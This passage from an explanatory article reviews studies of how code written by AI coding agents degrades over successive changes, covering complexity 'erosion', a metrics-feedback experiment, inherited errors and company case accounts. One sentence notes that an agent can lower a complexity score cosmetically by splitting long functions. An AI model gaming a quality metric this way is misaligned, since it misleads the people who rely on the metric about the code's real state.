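Orlanski and colleagues also measured erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with more than ten possible paths through them. Erosion rose in 77% of the runs. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, repeating nearly the same code for each of seven options. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' programs and 0.34 in 473 Python projects on GitHub. Instructions to avoid such code made the agents' initial code tidier but did not slow its decline in quality, and they raised the cost of a stage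 by 12%.

The evidence that early bad design caused the doubled cost is thin. Across the runs, erosion had a correlation of only 0.17 with the cost of the next stage and −0.02 with its pass rate, while the number of lines had a correlation of 0.50 with cost. Larger programs take more reading, whoever wrote them, and later stages may be harder. Orlanski and colleagues did not run the later stages from clean code, so they cannot separate these causes.

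A newer experiment nearly eliminated the erosion but left success about the same. *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) tested four newer models, among them Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 35 of the same problems. After each change to the code, a program listed the functions that had become too complex, and the agent could simplify them before continuing. A comparison group received the same general advice without the measurements, and its erosion at the last stage was between 0.43 and 0.70 for three of the models and 0.05 for Haiku. With the list, erosion stayed at or below 0.022 for all four models at every stage. Some of this was cosmetic, since an agent can lower the score by splitting a long function, but for three of the models the number of branches in the code also fell by 14 to 16%.

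In the comparison group, 67 to 78% of hidden tests passed at the last stage, and the list made no detectable difference to that share. This figure isn't comparable with the 14.8%, which is the share of stages with no failures. The messages made up about 1% of the tokens or less, so an early check on tidiness adds little to the token count, but leaving it out did not measurably reduce correctness over three to eight stages. Chapados and colleagues expect a benefit in programs of millions of lines, which nobody has yet tested.

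### Errors that the next agent inherits

*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the control missing from SlopCodeBench. It used 100 sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier code and once from the agent's. Five agent systems with two models produced 1,996 pairs of attempts.

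Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code than when they started from the developers' code. When the tests of earlier changes also had to pass, they succeeded 19.6% of the time from their own code and 33.6% from the developers'. Nearly all of this gap came from errors already in the agents' code. In 68% of cases, that code failed earlier tests before the new task began. Only 1.9% of those cases ended with all tests passing, compared with 23.7% when agents started the same tasks from the developers' code. In the other 32% of cases, agents did about as well from their own code (56.6%) as from the developers' (54.3%).

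In one example, an agent working on the unidiff library made a first change that split its input wrongly. The agent succeeded at the next task when it was given the developers' code, but failed when it was given its own code because it reused the faulty logic.

The 1.9% partly follows from the definition, because inherited failures count against the new task. It also comes from a setting where agents couldn't see the failing tests and weren't asked to look. The projects were small, with a median of 1,744 lines, and three changes are too few for bad design to matter much. Still, the result fits the three company projects well. When agent-written code worked, it was no harder to build on than code written by people, and the errors that lasted were the ones that nothing had exposed.

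### When correcting later was cheap

At Bun, the compiler and tests exposed errors and showed where they were, and at OpenAI, programs and reviewing agents did much of the same work. This kind of feedback from the environment seemed to help software agents recover in Rahman and colleagues' runs. It also makes the ease of late correction hard to interpret, because when a team catches most errors within minutes, the few it catches late can look harmless. The 171 human projects, in which late fixes took about as much effort as early ones, likewise came from teams that reviewed everything early.

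The changes were also reversible in practice, because git keeps the earlier version of the source code after a merge. Sumner pointed out that merging the port was not the same as releasing it. If the agents at OpenAI or Cursor had been altering customers' records, withdrawing the code would not have restored the records, as Grigorev learned with his database.

These projects had spare agents to make the repairs. According to R&D World, Cursor gave Lin an essentially unlimited token budget, and few teams could assign 64 copies of Claude to a list of compiler errors. For a team with one agent and a monthly limit, every correction displaces new work, and Lopopolo's condition about throughput no longer holds.

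The condition about users is the weakest, because only Cursor's browser had none. OpenAI's product had hundreds of users inside the company and some outside testers, who presumably expected faults and could report them to its makers. The new Bun reached ordinary Claude Code users, but only after it had passed all its tests.

All three accounts come from the people who ran the projects, and their employers sell the agents or tools involved. Böckeler notes that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Successful projects may also be overrepresented, since a team whose loosely checked codebase collapsed would have little reason to write about it. Only Cursor tried strict and loose checking on the same project, and Lin describes the difference without measuring it. None of the accounts shows how repair time varied with how long an error had gone unnoticed.
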